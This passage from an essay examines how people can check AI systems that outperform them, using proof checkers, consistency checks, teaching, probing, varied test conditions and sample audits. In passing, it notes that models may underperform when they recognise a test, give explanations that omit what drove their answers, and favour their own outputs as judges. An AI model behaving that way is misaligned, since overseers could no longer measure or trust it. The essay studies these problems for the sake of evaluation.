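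Neither reaction is good evidence that a result is false. An editor can reasonably reject a paper for being unreadable, but an unreadable proof may still be valid, and Sol may have been unable to follow a stronger model's argument. A proof checked in Lean would establish the result despite both reactions. Lean would also reject a proof with a wrong sign, even if an enthusiast had admired it. The great strength of proof checkers is that they can correct a person or machine that has misapplied a standard, whether by being too harsh or too generous.

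Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. That would help people judge the model as well as its theorems. A model that solves 372 problems out of 4,000 may be very good at mathematics or may have attempted many easy problems, and a list of successes doesn't show which.

### What a valid proof leaves open

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs. Lean had correctly accepted the code, but people who read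 the paper to learn why the theorem was true were studying an argument that nobody had checked.

A mismatch between the code and the announcement can matter more. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in a precise mathematical sense, which was supposed to answer part of another prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code, and the mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. Woit has little patience with OpenAI, but his objection doesn't depend on any mistake in the proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he describes the committee's assessments as mainly checking that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. The kernel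 cannot check this agreement.

A checker doesn't test whether a result is new, either. All ten of the August results had Lean proofs, yet experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the solutions were already in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

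People can also miss a proof's importance. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that in December outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also solves a harder problem than the intended one, about how large a circuit has to be to carry out certain calculations. A checker can accept a proof like this without flagging it for a closer look. The model's other published proofs may contain more results that nobody has noticed.

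Human understanding may also lag behind machine proofs. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that one of OpenAI's October proofs simplified his own work, but he told the *Financial Times* that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, adds that the proof was still unverified. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof, obtained with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), another summary, describes the claim as still under assessment, though some Lean users were fully confident in it, but according to 72news.ru, researchers had verified it that week. Alpöge said it was strange that answers now often arrive before explanations.

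Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, thinks it matters to know why a theorem is true, not just that it is true. Suppose a mathematician goes further and counts a system as intelligent about mathematics only if it can make a proof understandable to others. He could accept every Lean proof that OpenAI has published and still deny that the model is intelligent. He and an admirer of the model would then openly disagree about the criterion, and more proofs wouldn't settle it.

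### Outcomes in the world

Outside mathematics, people can often check a decision by waiting to see what happens. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew it worked because their patients felt better, and people could judge a drug designed by a machine in the same way, even if they couldn't understand the machine's reasoning.

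This method finds only what somebody measures. In the 1950s thalidomide helped people sleep, as its makers intended, but it also caused terrible injuries to unborn children, which nobody had tested for. If a machine chose drugs by a criterion slightly different from ours, trials would reveal the difference only if they measured something on which the two criteria differed. Some outcomes also arrive too late to help us judge a plan's author. A plan for storing nuclear waste, for example, may take ten thousand years to succeed.

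### Consistency where nobody knows the answer

People can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right, even when they can't check either one separately. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to three subjects where people can't supply the correct answers.

In chess, the researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a complicated position is for White, but swapping the colours and turning the board round shouldn't change how good it is for the player whose turn it is. The researchers found positions that Leela judged favourable in one version and unfavourable in an equivalent one. In forecasting, GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get better and then worse over the years, although a record can't get worse. In law, the researchers found an AI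 judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his criminal record. An extra felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail, so the error can be detected without knowing whether he deserved it.

Paleka and colleagues followed this up with *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures the size of an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price in dollars equal to the probability it gives that event. If it gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.60 and no rain 0.55, a trader can sell it one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.15, pay out $1 whatever the weather, and keep 15 cents. A consistent forecaster's two probabilities would add up to 1, and the trader would make nothing. Forecasters that scored well on such checks also tended to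 be more accurate, so the checks give some early evidence of how accurate a forecaster is on questions that won't be resolved for years.

Consistency checks provide limited evidence, because a system can be consistent and wrong. A forecaster that gave every event a probability of 0.5 would pass the test about rain. So would one that reported every probability backwards, giving 0.9 to an event it had estimated at 0.1. A different check would catch the second forecaster, because a record is at least as likely to be broken by 2040 as by 2030, and the backwards forecaster would imply the opposite. But no consistency check would catch a forecaster whose predictions were perfectly coherent but didn't match what happens in the world.

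The rules also come from people, who can get them wrong. For example, the same chess position can have different values in two games if the players in one have already reached it twice, because a third occurrence lets either player claim a draw. A tester who forgot this would count a correct answer as a contradiction. So an inconsistency means that either the system or the rule is wrong. It will usually be the system, but when the system is much better than its testers, they should at least check the rule.

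Consistency checks are least helpful when a system applies a different criterion consistently. The compressors, hypothetical systems that rate one another by how short their programs are, could pass every such check. They would give the same program the same rating each time, and if they rated A above B and B above C, they would rate A above C. Their human graders could still believe that the ratings measured how much the programs helped users.

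### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A more ambitious approach is to find out what the machine has learned and teach it to people. Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person.

They began inside AlphaZero's network. At every position the network computes a long list of numbers, which we can call *z*. Schut and colleagues compared the lists along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, that told them apart:

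*v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(rejected), at each step of the line

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If the preferred line gives (3, 1) and the rejected one (1, 1), the weights (1, 0) work because they score the preferred line 3 and the rejected one 1. The researchers favoured solutions in which most weights are zero, because a pattern that depends on a few numbers is more likely to be one idea. Each *v* was a candidate chess concept that had no name and that nobody had asked for.

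Many candidate concepts would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games, and if another program could learn it. To test the second condition, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

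Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set of puzzles than in the first. They received no explanation in words, so anything they learned came from the examples.

This is encouraging, but only four players took part. If the teaching had made no difference and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance about once in sixteen tries. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. The players may have learned something more general, such as that the answer to these puzzles is usually a move they would normally dismiss, which would raise their scores without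 teaching them any particular concept.

If none of the grandmasters had improved, there would have been several possible explanations besides AlphaZero's ideas being beyond human understanding. The pattern in the network might not have been an idea, the examples might have been badly chosen, or a few hours of study might have been too short. Checking whether a weaker program can learn from the examples helps with the first of these, because if the program learns and a grandmaster doesn't, there was probably something to learn. Researchers would also have to try better examples, longer courses and different students before concluding that people *can't* learn it, and even then another teacher might succeed.

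The same filter limits what the grandmasters' progress shows. It removed concepts that a program couldn't learn from a set of examples, and those may include the ones that people would have found hardest. The progress therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many of the rest they could learn.

A machine can also be asked to explain itself in words, and OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. This seems simpler, but an explanation can leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and justified the choice with reasons that didn't mention the pattern. A student who learned from those explanations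 would learn a method the models weren't using. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether the lesson helped on new puzzles.

### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for a criterion directly in the numbers a network computes. The most common tool is a *probe*, a simple program used to predict some fact from those numbers. If a probe reliably predicts from a chess network's numbers whether White is ahead on pieces, then those numbers contain that information.

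Work on the board game Othello shows both the promise of this method and its main danger. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and then tested whether it tracked the board anyway. Simple probes did badly at reading off whether each square was black, white or empty, though more complicated ones succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that simple probes worked well when used to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board in a simple way, but in terms that the first researchers hadn't thought to use.

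"Black" and "white" are natural terms for someone looking at a board, and a less persistent group might well have concluded that the model had no clear picture of one. Millière and Rathkopf recommend treating human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which are starting points for research, not conditions that a machine has to meet. The Othello researchers started with human categories and found something real because they were willing to change them.

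The opposite danger is finding human concepts that aren't there. One popular technique, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's activity into thousands of separate patterns, which a person or another model then labels by looking at the texts that trigger them. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks with randomly set connections, which had learned nothing. The patterns scored about as well for intelligibility as those from trained networks. Text is full of regularities, and a pattern that responds to one of them can get a sensible-looking label even when the network doesn't use it.

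The usual safeguard is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In the Othello model, researchers changed the internal record of a square, and the model's next moves shifted to ones legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence than a label because it shows that the model uses the record.

Inspection might therefore reveal that a system's rating of "ability" measures something other than what its users suppose. Someone who probed the compressors for helpfulness would probably find it, as long as helpful members also wrote short programs. But if the rating changed when she altered the internal estimate of a program's length, and not when she altered the estimate of its helpfulness, she would learn that the rating measured length. She would have to think of length before she could run this test. None of these methods would work on the program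 that does all its reasoning under encryption.

### Varying the conditions

A simpler experiment is to change one test condition at a time, without examining the machine's internals, and see whether the score changes. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness or the amount of reasoning greatly changed some models' scores. A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability.

Experimenters have to guess which conditions matter. Ten conditions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and experimenters may never try the one that would reveal an ability, so it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

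The same method also applies to criteria. If two criteria nearly always agree, people can tell which one a system is using by building a case on which they disagree. Ventilators produced such cases for the two criteria of death. The compressors' graders could add a member that is extremely helpful to users but writes long programs. If the group rates it badly, the graders can stop believing that the ratings measure help. This seems the most direct way to expose an unnoticed difference, but people have to suspect a difference before they would think to test for it.

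### Why more auditing may not help

Suppose a machine sorts 1,000 pieces of work into good and bad by its own criterion, and people want to know how often its verdicts match those of the human criterion. They can judge 900 of the pieces. The other 100 are too long or too strange for them to judge, so a match there means agreement with the verdict people would reach if they had enough time and help.

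| Items | Number | Rate of agreement | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can judge | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| People cannot judge | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 875 |

The true figure is 87.5%, but auditors can sample only from the 900, so they report about 95%. A larger sample makes their estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Checking 100 items will usually give a result within about four points of 95%, and checking all 900 will give exactly 95%.

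The auditors know of 855 agreements and nothing about the other 100 items, so they can conclude only that overall agreement lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. That range is as wide as the share of items that nobody can judge. If that share grew to half, with the same rates of agreement, the true figure would fall to 57.5% while the audit's figure stayed at 95%. This is a concern if people give machines harder work as the machines improve.

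AI judges could mark the remaining 100 items, but people would then have to decide which judge to trust. Suppose two AI judges have each agreed with people on all 900 items that people can judge. On the other 100, one judge applies the human criterion and agrees with the machine on 20. The other applies the machine's criterion and agrees with it on all 100. The first reports 87.5% agreement overall and the second 95.5%. People can't use the judges' records on the 900 items to choose between them, because those records are identical. They would have to know whether a judge's criterion matches theirs on items they can't judge, which is what they wanted to find out about the machine. Models' tendency to prefer their own answers is another reason for caution, but the problem would remain even if every AI judge were unbiased.

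Making a few of the difficult items judgeable would help much more. If experts picked 20 of the 100 at random and spent months on each, they would expect to find about 4 agreements. Even that small sample would rule out a rate near 95%. Choosing the 20 that looked most manageable would mean auditing easy items again. Some items may remain impossible to judge however long the experts have.

OpenAI's manuscripts raise the same difficulty. The results with Lean proofs are probably not a random sample, because some areas of mathematics are much easier to formalize in Lean than others. So even if all of those results are correct, that is weak evidence about the error rate in the rest.

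### Which methods can find which divergences

People don't need to detect an open difference, because both sides already know about it, but some methods can help them understand the other side's criterion and decide what they think of it.

| Method | Misapplied criterion | Open difference | Unnoticed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and outcomes | Can show who was wrong about a particular result | Leave it where it was, since both sides can accept the result | Miss it unless someone compares what was proved or measured with what people wanted |
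| Consistency checks | Catch some errors without an answer key | Show whether the machine applies its criterion steadily | Miss any criterion that the machine applies consistently |
| Teaching people | Can show that experts undervalued a move or a method | Can help people decide whether the machine's criterion is worth adopting | May reveal it, if the concept is one that people can learn |
| Looking inside | Can separate a general method from memorised answers | Can show what the machine's criterion responds to | May reveal it, if researchers are ready to drop their own categories |
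| Varying the conditions | Can show that an obstacle or a shortcut explains a score | Can show how often the two criteria disagree, and where | The most direct method, once someone suspects a difference and builds a case to test it |
| Auditing a sample | Finds errors on items that people can judge | Measures disagreement on those items only | Misses it when the criteria differ mainly on the other items |
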